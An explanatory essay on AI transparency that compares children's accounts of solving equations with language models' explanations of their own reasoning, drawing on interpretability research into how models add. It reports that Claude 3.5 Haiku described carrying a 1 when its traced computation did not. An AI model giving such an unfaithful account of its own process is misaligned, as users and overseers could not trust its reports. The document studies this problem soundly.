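# Why AI transparency is hard: what a child solving an equation shows about explaining a model's reasoning

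## What is being asked when someone asks how an answer was reached?

AI transparency is the extent to which people can find out how an artificial intelligence system works and why it produces its outputs. A company can publish how it tests its models and what went wrong after release, or describe the texts it trained them on. Someone who has just received an answer from a chatbot usually wants something narrower, which is to know how the system got from the question to the answer. This kind of transparency is the subject here. It matters most to lay users, people who use a model's answers without training in machine learning and often without the knowledge to check them.

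A school exercise contains much of the difficulty. A teacher gives a child the equation 3x + 5 = 20, and she writes x = 5. When the teacher asks how she got it, she says, "I took away 5, then divided by 3." The answer is right and the explanation is the one in the textbook. The teacher still doesn't know what the child did, because several quite different things would have put the same 5 on the page:

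- She did what she describes. She subtracted 5 from both sides, leaving 3x = 15, and divided both sides by 3, leaving x = 5. This is the balance method, so called because doing the same thing to both sides keeps the equation level.
- She tried whole numbers. With x = 4 the left side comes to 17, which is too small. With x = 5 it comes to 20, and she stopped.
- She remembered the answer from an earlier lesson, or copied it from her neighbour.
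- She followed a faulty rule, "write down the number standing beside the x term". Beside 3x stands a 5.

Most of this list comes from classrooms. Linsell, Savell and colleagues (2007), in *Early algebraic thinking*, interviewed New Zealand pupils about equations such as 3n – 8 = 19 and sorted their methods into about a dozen strategies, including known number facts, counting, guess and check, working backwards, and formal operations on the equation as a whole. Many pupils mixed strategies, working backwards for a step and then finishing with a remembered fact or a guess. They got stuck when large or decimal numbers ruled out remembering and guessing.

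### Process, account and justification

In this report, the *process* is whatever actually happened between the question and the answer. An *account* is any statement of how someone or something arrived at an answer, whoever gives it and whether or not it is true. The child's sentence is an account of her own process, and if the teacher says "she looked at her neighbour's sheet", that is an account of it too. A *justification* is a set of steps showing that an answer is right, whether or not anyone used those steps to find it.

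The child's sentence happens to be both an account and a justification, which makes the two easy to confuse. The justification is valid. If 3x + 5 equals 20, then 3x must equal 15, and if 3x equals 15, then x must equal 5. Each step also works in reverse, so 5 is the only solution. This reasoning depends only on the equation and arithmetic, so it would hold even if she had copied the 5 and picked up the sentence from the blackboard. Linsell and colleagues, and Falle in *From Arithmetic to Algebra*, report something similar in pupils who recall a number fact and then describe the textbook operation.

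The justification leaves open what philosophers call the basing relation, the tie between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it, as opposed to other good reasons she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised in 1971. A lawyer defends a man whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer trusts card readings completely, so when a reading clears his client of the eighth killing, he believes it. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion. He can see that the argument works, but he holds the belief only because of the cards. The crimes are so grisly, and the wish to have caught the killer so strong, that the argument alone could never have convinced him.

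Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge of his client's innocence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, since the lawyer had based his belief on the cards alone. They disagreed about how much credit the lawyer deserves. A court could ignore that question, because a sound argument clears the client whatever persuaded his lawyer. But if someone asked the lawyer how he came to believe his client was innocent, and he replied with the argument, he would mislead them.

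### Four things an account can be

An account is *faithful* if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing to its reader. Researchers who study language models make the same distinction, usually crediting a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. If the child tried 4 and then 5, her sentence is unfaithful but still plausible. An account can also be faithful but implausible. "I wrote down the number next to the 3x" might be exactly true, but a teacher could easily take it for a joke.

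Faithfulness comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on putting a model's internal numbers into words, also takes this view from Jacovi and Goldberg. The mixed strategies in New Zealand show what partial faithfulness might look like. Suppose the child took away 5, looked at 3x = 15, and remembered that three fives are fifteen. The explanation "I took away 5, then divided by 3" would then be true only of the first step.

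An account is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that affected the answer. Suppose the child did subtract and divide, but made a mistake and got 6, then noticed a 5 on her neighbour's sheet and went back to find her error. "I took away 5, then divided by 3" is faithful about the steps it mentions, but it is incomplete because it omits the neighbour's answer, without which she would have handed in a 6.

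Lastly, an account is *legible* if its reader can follow it, which depends on the reader. "I applied inverse operations" is legible to the teacher and probably not to the child's younger brother. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility of a language model's written working from 0 to 4, and notes that confused or uninformative working can still count as legible. It also scores coverage, which is whether someone with the user's expertise could follow the working to the same answer without supplying any non-trivial steps. Coverage differs from completeness, which depends on whether anything left off the page helped to produce the answer. The child's sentence would do well on both scores even if she had copied.

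### Why algebra is a kind example

A teacher who cares only whether x = 5 is right doesn't need to know how the child reached it. She can put 5 back into the equation and get 3 × 5 + 5 = 20, or she can check the two steps. Either check justifies the answer, even if the child's account of how they reached it is unfaithful.

Few of the questions people bring to an expert or a machine have answers they can check by substitution, as a child can with an equation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income. That is a respectable reason, but she can't use it to verify the decision, and plenty of people with her income do get loans. If her postcode tipped the decision, the stated reason conceals what she would want to contest. Similarly, a patient who hears that the symptoms fit a diagnosis can't tell whether they would fit three other illnesses equally well, or whether they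 led to the diagnosis at all. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which doesn't necessarily aim to explain how anyone made it. That may be enough when the reader can verify the justification. When she can't, she tends to treat it as evidence about the process, and it may be very poor evidence.

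### What knowing the process adds

Even in algebra, the process matters because it determines how the child will answer the next problem. Given 3x + 5 = 26, she will write 7 if she balances equations, but 5 again if she copies the number added to the x term.

Children do invent faulty rules like this one and get right answers from them. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, described a twelve-year-old whose teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny had his own rule for decimals. He worked with the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and gave the answer the same number of places. This works for multiplication, so he correctly made 8 × .4 equal to 3.2. But he used the same rule for addition, and made .3 + .4 equal to .07. Benny had got a long way in his course before anyone asked him to explain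 how he reached his answers. The course moved pupils on when they scored 80 percent or better on its tests, and Erlwanger complained that these tests rewarded correct answers regardless of how the pupil had obtained them.

Once someone identifies a rule like Benny's, the errors stop looking random. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, give the example of a pupil who adds 216 and 13 correctly but makes 328 + 917 come to 1345, which is 100 too many. The pupil correctly carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but then forgets to drop it and adds it again in the hundreds. Nothing is carried in 216 + 13, so the fault doesn't show. Brown and colleagues turned this kind of diagnosis into a computer game for teachers, with a simulated pupil who had one such fault. To win, the player had to answer five new problems exactly as the simulated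 pupil would, mistakes included, rather than just describe the fault in words. This is a demanding but fair test of whether someone knows a process.

### How a language model produces an answer, and then an explanation

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model contains numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model becomes good at predicting the next token in existing text. Further training then favours the kinds of response that its developers want. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

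When a user types "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", the model turns the tokens into numbers. In one pass, it combines these numbers with its weights, layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are the *activations*, and a different equation would give different ones. The pass ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs another pass for the next token. If the reply is "x = 5", a single pass produces the 5, and the process behind it is whatever happened in the activations during that pass and the ones before it. The user sees the three or four tokens of the reply but none of the activations.

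Many current models write out working before they answer. The model produces this text, called the *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, token by token like any other text. It reads well, and Alona Fyshe, in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), written for the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares it to what a tutor might say while helping a student. She warns that it is not always faithful to the computation underneath. Because the working comes first, later passes take it as input, so it can at least affect the answer.

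An *after-the-fact explanation* has no such opportunity. The user reads "x = 5" and types "How did you get that?" The program now has the equation, the answer and the new question as its text, and it continues as before, one pass per token, until it has produced something like "I subtracted 5 from both sides, then divided by 3." Many textbooks and worked solutions contain that sentence, so it would be a very likely continuation no matter how the program had arrived at 5.

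Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a real explanation of an output would draw on facts about the mechanism, such as the weights or activations involved. Asking a model to explain itself only runs the model again, and the new output has no better access to the mechanism than the output it is supposed to explain. Sarkar proposes calling this new output an "exoplanation" to mark that it comes from outside. Asking for an answer and an explanation together ("What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.") doesn't solve the problem. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the part that reads as an explanation is still ungrounded. His cautionary example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied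 that it was and that it could be found in legal databases.

An explanation can be accurate even without such access, so Sarkar goes too far when he concludes that it cannot reflect the mechanism "accurately or otherwise". A child with no insight into her own thinking may still recite the balance method on a day when she used it, and her account is then true. The premise that a model lacks this access is also open to question. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each pass draws on intermediate results from earlier positions in the same text, so some trace of how the 5 arose could in principle influence the explanation that follows. Still, nothing in the way a model generates text ensures that its explanation matches the process that produced the answer. This weaker claim is nearly as awkward for a lay user, because reading an explanation more carefully won't settle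 whether it is faithful.

Sarkar would keep these texts. He argues that when a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does and how it works, and that an account of the neural network would only get in the way. She can try out a formula for herself, as she can an equation.

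## Can a child say how she solved the problem?

To check what a child says about her own thinking, a researcher needs evidence besides the child's word. In simple arithmetic, the time she takes to answer can provide it. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second graders problems of the form a + b − b, such as 18 + 7 − 7. A child can add 7 to 18 and then subtract it, or notice that the sevens cancel and just say 18. Second graders calculate slowly, so a very quick answer suggests the child used the shortcut, whatever she says she did.

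### Using a shortcut before reporting it

*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The experiment ran for eight weekly sessions, and the children explained how they had solved each problem right after solving it. In four of the sessions, one group got only a + b − b problems, while the other got an equal mixture of these and problems like 18 + 7 − 5, where nothing cancels.

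The researchers classified each answer by its speed, the child's behaviour and her explanation. If she took 8 seconds or more, and her behaviour and words showed that she was adding and subtracting, they counted the answer as a calculation. If she answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that she hadn't added or subtracted, they counted it as the shortcut. Sometimes a child answered just as quickly, with no sign of calculating, but said that she had added and subtracted. Siegler calls this the unconscious shortcut.

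Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Their solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before the first unreported shortcut to less than 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it. They still told the researcher that they had solved that problem by adding and subtracting.

Among children who got only a + b − b problems, 80% reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it. At the start of the next week's session, though, fewer than 35% of them used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again.

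*Unconscious Insights*, a short article on the same experiment, reports that most of the second graders described the shortcut perfectly well a few problems after they first used it, so they didn't lack the words for it. It is harder to rule out that they knew what they were doing and thought it sounded like cheating, because timing children can't show whether they are unaware of a shortcut or unwilling to admit to it. But the reluctance would have to wear off within about five problems, so growing awareness seems more likely. In either case, the child's first account was unfaithful.

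Siegler and Araya later wrote a computer simulation of these children. A simulated child can report a method once the number of times she has used it, multiplied by the average time it takes, passes a threshold. A 3-second shortcut would have to occur four times to count as much as one 12-second calculation. This would explain why the quickest methods are the last ones children can describe. But Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to reproduce these results, so its success is weak evidence that children work the same way.

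### When the hands and the words disagree

Children also gesture while they explain things, and their gestures don't always match what they say. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow studied this in 1988 by asking nine- and ten-year-olds to solve six problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4 and explain each answer. The two sides have to be equal, so the missing number is 8. Children who haven't grasped this often add all four numbers and write 16, or add the three numbers before the equals sign and write 12. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993), in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition*, describe a boy who said "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" while pointing at the 5, the 3, both 4s and then the blank. He was describing how to get 12 but pointing to the numbers that add up to 16.

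Mismatches between gesture and speech predict who will learn. None of the children in the 1988 study could solve the problems before the lesson, so their marks gave no indication of who would benefit from it. But those whose hands and words often disagreed were more likely to benefit. In a later study of 58 children, Goldin-Meadow and her co-authors counted the methods each child showed across six explanations. The average child showed 1.28 methods only in gesture and 0.28 only in speech.

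Researchers could be reading too much into children's gestures. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998), in *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands*, checked this by giving children a second task that didn't involve gesture. An experimenter wrote possible answers to a problem such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, and the child rated each one from 1 ("wrong") to 4 ("right"). The main comparison was among 17 children who had shown some methods only in gesture. On average, they gave 2.99 to answers from methods they had put into words, 2.05 to answers from methods they had only gestured, and 1.55 to answers from methods they had not shown at all. Their gestures therefore did reflect something they knew, though they didn't trust it much, since a 2 meant "maybe wrong".

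The ratings don't show what a child does with the gestured method while she is solving the problem. She gestures while explaining an answer she has already written, so the second method might occur to her only then. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues tested this by having children solve equations while trying to remember a list of words. The children who tended to mismatch got almost no equations right, the same as the others, but they remembered fewer words. The researchers infer that these children were working harder because two methods were active at once while they solved each problem. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Researchers can't randomly assign children to mismatch or not, so the two groups may have differed in some other way that affected their memory.

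Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998) take a different view in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*, although Alibali also co-authored the article on the memory experiment. They suggest that children consider the gestured method but don't use it to get the answer, so that the gesture shows what a child has noticed about the problem. In their experiment with 51 fourth graders, they told some children to notice where the equals sign was. These children were then more likely than the others to produce new methods in gesture alone. Almost all the new methods in the study were wrong, and nobody had told the children whether their answers were right.

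A 1976 experiment by Siegler fits this view. He asked children which side of a balance scale would go down. Many five-year-olds and eight-year-olds went by weight alone, but the eight-year-olds moved their heads in ways that suggested they had also noticed how far each weight was from the middle. A further test confirmed that they had noticed distance, though they weren't yet using it to answer. They were also more likely than the five-year-olds to learn a better rule when Siegler taught them.

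The two views of gesture differ less than they seem to. A child can write only one number in the blank, and if she writes 12, she didn't get it by adding all four numbers, however active that method was in her mind. The views still differ on whether the second method influenced her as she worked. If it made her doubt the 12 and recheck it, then "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" is faithful but incomplete. If she merely noticed the last 4, her account leaves out nothing that affected the answer.

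### A true account of a wrong method

Benny, the twelve-year-old with his own rule for decimals, described his methods accurately, unlike the children who misreported their shortcut. But many of those methods were wrong.

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top number to the bottom number and put in a decimal point. For 2/10 he added 2 and 10, got 12, and wrote 1.2, when the right answer is 0.2. He turned 5/10 into 1.5. When Erlwanger gave him 4/11, he got 1.5 again, because those numbers also add up to 15. Erlwanger asked whether it would matter if they turned the fraction over to make 11/4, and Benny said it wouldn't change at all. When turning decimals into fractions, he thought .5 could be any fraction whose two numbers add up to 5, such as 3/2.

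Some of Benny's rules, such as the one for multiplying decimals, gave right answers. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, explain how he got past the 80 percent pass mark with the others. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and that the answer key listed only one form of each answer. So when the classroom aide marked him wrong, he concluded that his answer was right but in the wrong form. He looked for a pattern in the accepted answers and changed his own to match, which he told Erlwanger was "like a wild goose chase".

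Benny's explanations were much more reliable than his answers. He applied his rules consistently, so anyone who had listened to him could predict what he would write next. Erlwanger visited him twice a week for eight weeks and spent much of that time on remedial work. Five weeks later, he asked Benny for .3 + .4 again. Benny still answered .07, explaining as before that two decimals in the question called for two places in the answer. Measuring things unsettled him more. He knew that his height of 157.5 cm and his friend's height of 145.5 cm added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule for written sums gave 30.30.

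Benny could probably report his rules because he followed them deliberately, one step at a time. Leatham and Winiecke note that Erlwanger stopped using the word "misconception" in later versions of the study, because it reflects an adult's point of view about the child's work. That seems right if the aim is to learn how a child thinks. Benny's account of 2/10 accurately describes what he did, even though it fails as a justification.

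### Words that fit more than one method

In the early 1980s Derek Sleeman, who worked on computer programs that diagnose pupils' errors, called the faulty rules pupils use in algebra "mal-rules". Marilyn Matz argued at about the same time that these rules often come from applying a correct rule where it doesn't hold. A pupil who has learned that 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b may decide that √(a + b) equals √a + √b. Another, told that x is 6, reads 4x as 46, because in arithmetic two digits side by side mean tens and units.

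One common mal-rule is to carry a number across the equals sign without changing its sign. A pupil who does this to 3x + 5 = 20 gets 3x = 25 and then divides by 3. If her teacher asks what she did, she may well say, "I moved the 5 to the other side and divided by 3." This is a fair description of her steps. A classmate who solved the equation correctly could say the same thing, and only their answers would show the difference.

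A right answer can hide the method a student used. In a 2004 study, Kenneth Koedinger and Mitchell Nathan found that high school students solved simple algebra problems more often when they were written as stories than as equations. Many students used no formal algebra on the stories. Some guessed a number and tested it, and others started from the final amount and undid the steps one by one. For 3x + 5 = 20, undoing means starting from 20, subtracting 5, and dividing by 3.

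The child from the first section said, "I took away 5, then divided by 3." That sentence describes both undoing and the balance method, so she could be telling the truth and her teacher could still credit her with a method she has never used. The teacher could tell the two methods apart by giving her 3x + 5 = x + 15. The unknown is on both sides, so there is no final amount to start undoing from, but a child who balances can take away x and 5 from both sides and get 2x = 10.

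### When children's reports are right

Children's accounts of how they do simple arithmetic are often accurate, and at least once they were more accurate than the experts'. For about fifteen years, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so a child solving 3 + 6 would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The evidence was that solution times rose steadily with the smaller number, which is how many counts she has to make.

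*Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a study in which Siegler also asked the children how they had solved the problems. They named five methods, and most children named at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of the problems. Siegler then sorted the solution times by reported method. When the children said they had counted up, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in their times. For every other method, it explained less than 40%. The old theory had come from averaging the times of several methods together, and Siegler used the children's reports to separate them.

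The same article also shows that children can misreport how they solved a problem. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds addition problems over about 30 sessions to see when they would discover counting up from the larger number. Seven of the nine children did. Some of them knew that they were doing something new and that it was quicker. Others said they had counted from one, although the researchers had just heard them start at the larger number.

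That last result suggests that speed isn't the only reason children misreport their thinking, since counting out loud is slow and the researchers asked about it straight after each problem. The method was new to these children, as it was to the second graders who denied using a shortcut. The mismatched gestures also come from children who are about to change how they solve a problem. A child's report seems to be least accurate when her method is changing, which is also when a teacher may be especially curious about it.

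### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists have argued about this for adults as well. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who reviewed the use of verbal reports in 1980, held that people can report what they were paying attention to at the time. On this view, reports are most trustworthy when people think aloud or recall the steps immediately after finishing. They are less trustworthy when people have to reconstruct the steps much later, or are asked about something they never attended to, such as a general policy or a cause. Practice also makes reporting harder, because a well-practised skill leaves no intermediate results to notice. A child who subtracts 5 from 20 has to keep 15 in mind long enough to divide it, so she can report that step, but if she simply remembers the answer, she has no intermediate step to report.

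Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were far more pessimistic in a 1977 paper. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by relying on general ideas about what would be a good reason, without looking inward at all. Such an explanation is right whenever the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

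The stocking study doesn't show that children are wrong about how they do sums. The shoppers had to say why they chose as they did, and only a comparison of many shoppers reveals the influence of position. A child explaining an equation has to say what she did, which is the kind of question Ericsson and Simon thought people could answer. Siegler's addition results support this view.

Still, both theories help with the a + b − b experiment. Ericsson and Simon can explain why a child who had answered in under 3 seconds had so little to report. Nisbett and Wilson can explain why she said she had added and subtracted, instead of saying that she had no idea or that the answer just came to her. Anyone would expect a child to add and subtract with such a problem, and she had been doing so herself a minute earlier.

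School makes it easy for a child to repeat an explanation she was taught instead of describing what she did. In *Gestures Reveal Mental Models of Discrete and Continuous Change*, Alibali, Bassok and colleagues (1995) accept that people's spoken reports can be accurate, but note that the wording of a problem can influence how people describe solving it. They recorded four university students working on word problems and found that the students' gestures, which nobody had supplied, were sometimes more explicit than their speech about how they pictured the problem. A lesson on equations can shape a child's description more than a word problem does, because it supplies the explanation as well as the question. A child solving 3x + 5 = 20 may have heard "take away 5, then divide by 3" many times, so it is the obvious thing to say whether or not she did it.

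So her report deserves most trust when she has used the method for some time, its steps are slow enough to notice, and the teacher asks straight away what she did. It also helps to ask for something that the textbook sentence doesn't contain, such as the number she had in her head just before she got to 5. A child who subtracted first can say 15, and one who was trying out whole numbers and had just tested 4 might say 17. A child who remembered the answer had no such number, although a quick one could work out the 15 while the teacher waited.

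## What does a language model do when it works out a sum, and what does it say it did?

A teacher who wants to know what number a child had in her head has to ask her, but researchers can record a language model's activations and look for the number there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how the model added 36 and 59, then asked it how it had got the answer, and its explanation didn't match what they had traced.

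### Two calculations side by side

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gets 95, but it uses a different method and doesn't write out any steps.

To describe the route, the researchers needed units that a person can name. A model's basic components, called neurons, usually do several unrelated jobs each, so they trained a second model to imitate the first using 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers can tie to a meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". Only a small share of the features are active at any moment. From these the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a partial diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output.

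In the graph for 36 + 59, two calculations run in parallel. The first estimates the sum. Features for numbers of about the right size lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". The second works out only the last digit, but exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". The researchers call the middle feature on each path a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

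Neither path gives the answer by itself. A sum near 92 could be 89 or 94, and a sum that ends in 5 could be 25. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough, because this works whenever it is off by less than 5. Here it is off by 3.

No step in this description carries a 1. The school method needs a carry because it adds the units and the tens separately. The rough path works with both numbers in full, so its estimate already includes anything the units add to the tens.

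### How the researchers knew what each feature did

To label the features, the researchers gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and recorded how active each feature was just before the answer. They plotted the results on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other.

The shapes on the grid show what a feature responds to. All the pairs that add up to 92 lie on one diagonal line, so a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for "the first number ends in 6" would make ten evenly spaced stripes. The feature for 6 plus 9 responds to the two endings in either order, so it should appear as 200 dots in a regular pattern. People still have to choose the words for these shapes, and a label such as "near 92" is approximate. But the grid covers every case of two-digit addition, so anyone can check a label against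 all of them.

The researchers found the 6-plus-9 feature active in ordinary text where nobody had asked for a sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. It began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was 45. The feature was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* for which the model had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995.

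While the model was processing this reference, the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with the one for 9 plus 9. The model then predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

Replacing the feature gave evidence that it helps to produce the answer, which the grids couldn't establish. A feature might be active whenever a sum ends in 5 without contributing to the answer, just as a child might frown at every hard sum without the frown helping her. If the 6-plus-9 feature were like the frown, replacing it would have left the year at 1995. If the replacement had merely disrupted the model, almost any wrong year could have come out. Instead, the model gave 1998, which has the last digit of 9 + 9, and the rest of the date stayed the same.

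Similar experiments on 36 + 59 gave slightly less consistent results. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 both times, which is good evidence that the size of the sum and its last digit come from separate paths. The 91 suggests that the description of the last-digit path is incomplete.

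### The model's own account

The researchers then asked the model, as a user might, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of feature as before, so the new phrasing hadn't made it switch to the school method.

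The reply fully justifies the answer but only partly describes how the model reached it. The model combines the 6 and the 9, which is where the final 5 comes from. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1, and the reply leaves out the estimate. A faithful answer would have been something like "I knew it was a bit over 90 and had to end in 5", which many people would recognise from their own mental arithmetic.

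Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text includes many explanations by people who carried the 1, and the model learned to produce similar text. It had no examples of how to add within its own activations. Training adjusted its weights to make the right digits more likely, and this produced the two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same explanation.

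This is plausible, and it fits the way a model generates an after-the-fact explanation, but the study didn't test it. Researchers could test it by training one model on text where people explain addition by carrying and another on text where they explain it by estimating. If the explanation is right, the two models could describe their methods differently while adding in the same way. Anthropic also describes the model as seemingly "unaware" of its strategies, which goes further than the evidence, because the conversation shows only that one reply to one question didn't match the process. A different question might have drawn out a better reply.

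The finding is also limited to one small model, since superseded, that answered without writing out its working. A model that writes out its working before it answers may do the sum quite differently.

### Dials and rules of thumb

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who studied other models, proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb. Each neuron they studied responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, the result leaving a certain remainder on division, or the two numbers being the same. No single neuron can do the sum, but each makes some answers more likely, and the right answer gets the most support.

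In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models store numbers. In three models with six to eight billion weights each (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B), they found that the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 form a kind of helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Each number is a little further around and along the helix than the one before.

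Their helix has one straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a sits at the point (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), so numbers that differ by T share a point. For example, 6, 36 and 96 share a point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. The straight line represents the number's size.

Adding then works like turning a dial, which is why the method is called the Clock algorithm. On the circle of 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns. The full turn brings the dial back to its start, and the half turn takes it to 5. On the circle of 100, the two numbers are 36 and 59 hundredths of a turn, so the dial stops at 95. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the two numbers into the helix for their sum, and the later layers convert it into an answer.

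To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activations for that number with those for the right one, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. With the real activations, it rose by as much as 8.34. With activations reconstructed from the nine-term helix, it rose by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for an ordinary nine-term polynomial. So the helix captures most, but not all, of the information GPT-J uses for addition.

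In all of these descriptions, one part of the model tracks the last digit, another tracks the size, and the answer comes from combining the two. None of them resembles adding column by column from right to left. They differ on whether the model uses a single algorithm, such as the clock, or a bag of heuristics instead. Part of this difference may come from what the researchers chose to look at, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one of the parts that read the clock's dial.

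### The same sum in words and in code

Most of this work used bare sums such as "36+59=". A user is more likely to ask how much two bills come to, and the model might handle that differently. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether it does in three Llama-3 models by posing the same calculations as symbols, word problems and lines of Python code.

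For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers by how much they affected the answer, then picked out the ones that ranked highly in all three. Disabling these shared neurons made the models much worse at arithmetic, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

They also looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons fixed almost none.

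The repairs are weaker evidence about the calculation than those figures suggest. Many of the shared neurons respond to the result of the sum, so copying their activity may just copy the answer. The results do show that the model uses much of the same machinery for all three formats by the time it produces the answer. Naganna and colleagues also sorted the shared neurons by the kind of rule each one followed. In the largest model, about 54% of those used for addition followed the same kinds of rule in all three formats. For the other operations, the figure was between 20 and 25%, with a lot of partial overlap.

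So the mechanisms seem fairly stable when the wording changes, at least for addition. They may be less stable for other kinds of arithmetic.

### Is there a carry after all?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is worth re-examining, because an attribution graph shows only part of a model's computation and researchers have found signs of carries in other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports an experiment on one such model using probes, which are small programs trained to detect particular information in a model's activations. By the nineteenth layer, probes could detect with almost 100% accuracy whether a three-digit sum involved a carry, and in which column.

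A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of studying models, includes a case where this distinction mattered. The researchers swapped activations between sums with a carry and sums without one to find where a model stores the carry. They seemed to have found it at first, but in the sums they had chosen, the carry always coincided with a change in the answer's tens digit, so they had probably found the tens digit instead. When they chose the sums at random, the test failed completely.

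In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a stricter version on Olmo-3, a model with seven billion weights. Dalton used probes to read the carries from the model's activations, then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in sums where this should alter only one digit of the answer. Dalton tried three methods. One, which steered the activations in the direction the probes had found, failed. Another produced exactly the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs of sums in the finished model, and the third for none. Dalton acknowledges that the methods may have been at fault, or that the model may spread the carry over many places.

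*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and concludes that something else probably handles the carries between them. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest what that could be. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes a long answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to account for a carry before it has written the digits the carry comes from. They think the model estimates the carry as a smoothly varying quantity and then rounds it down.

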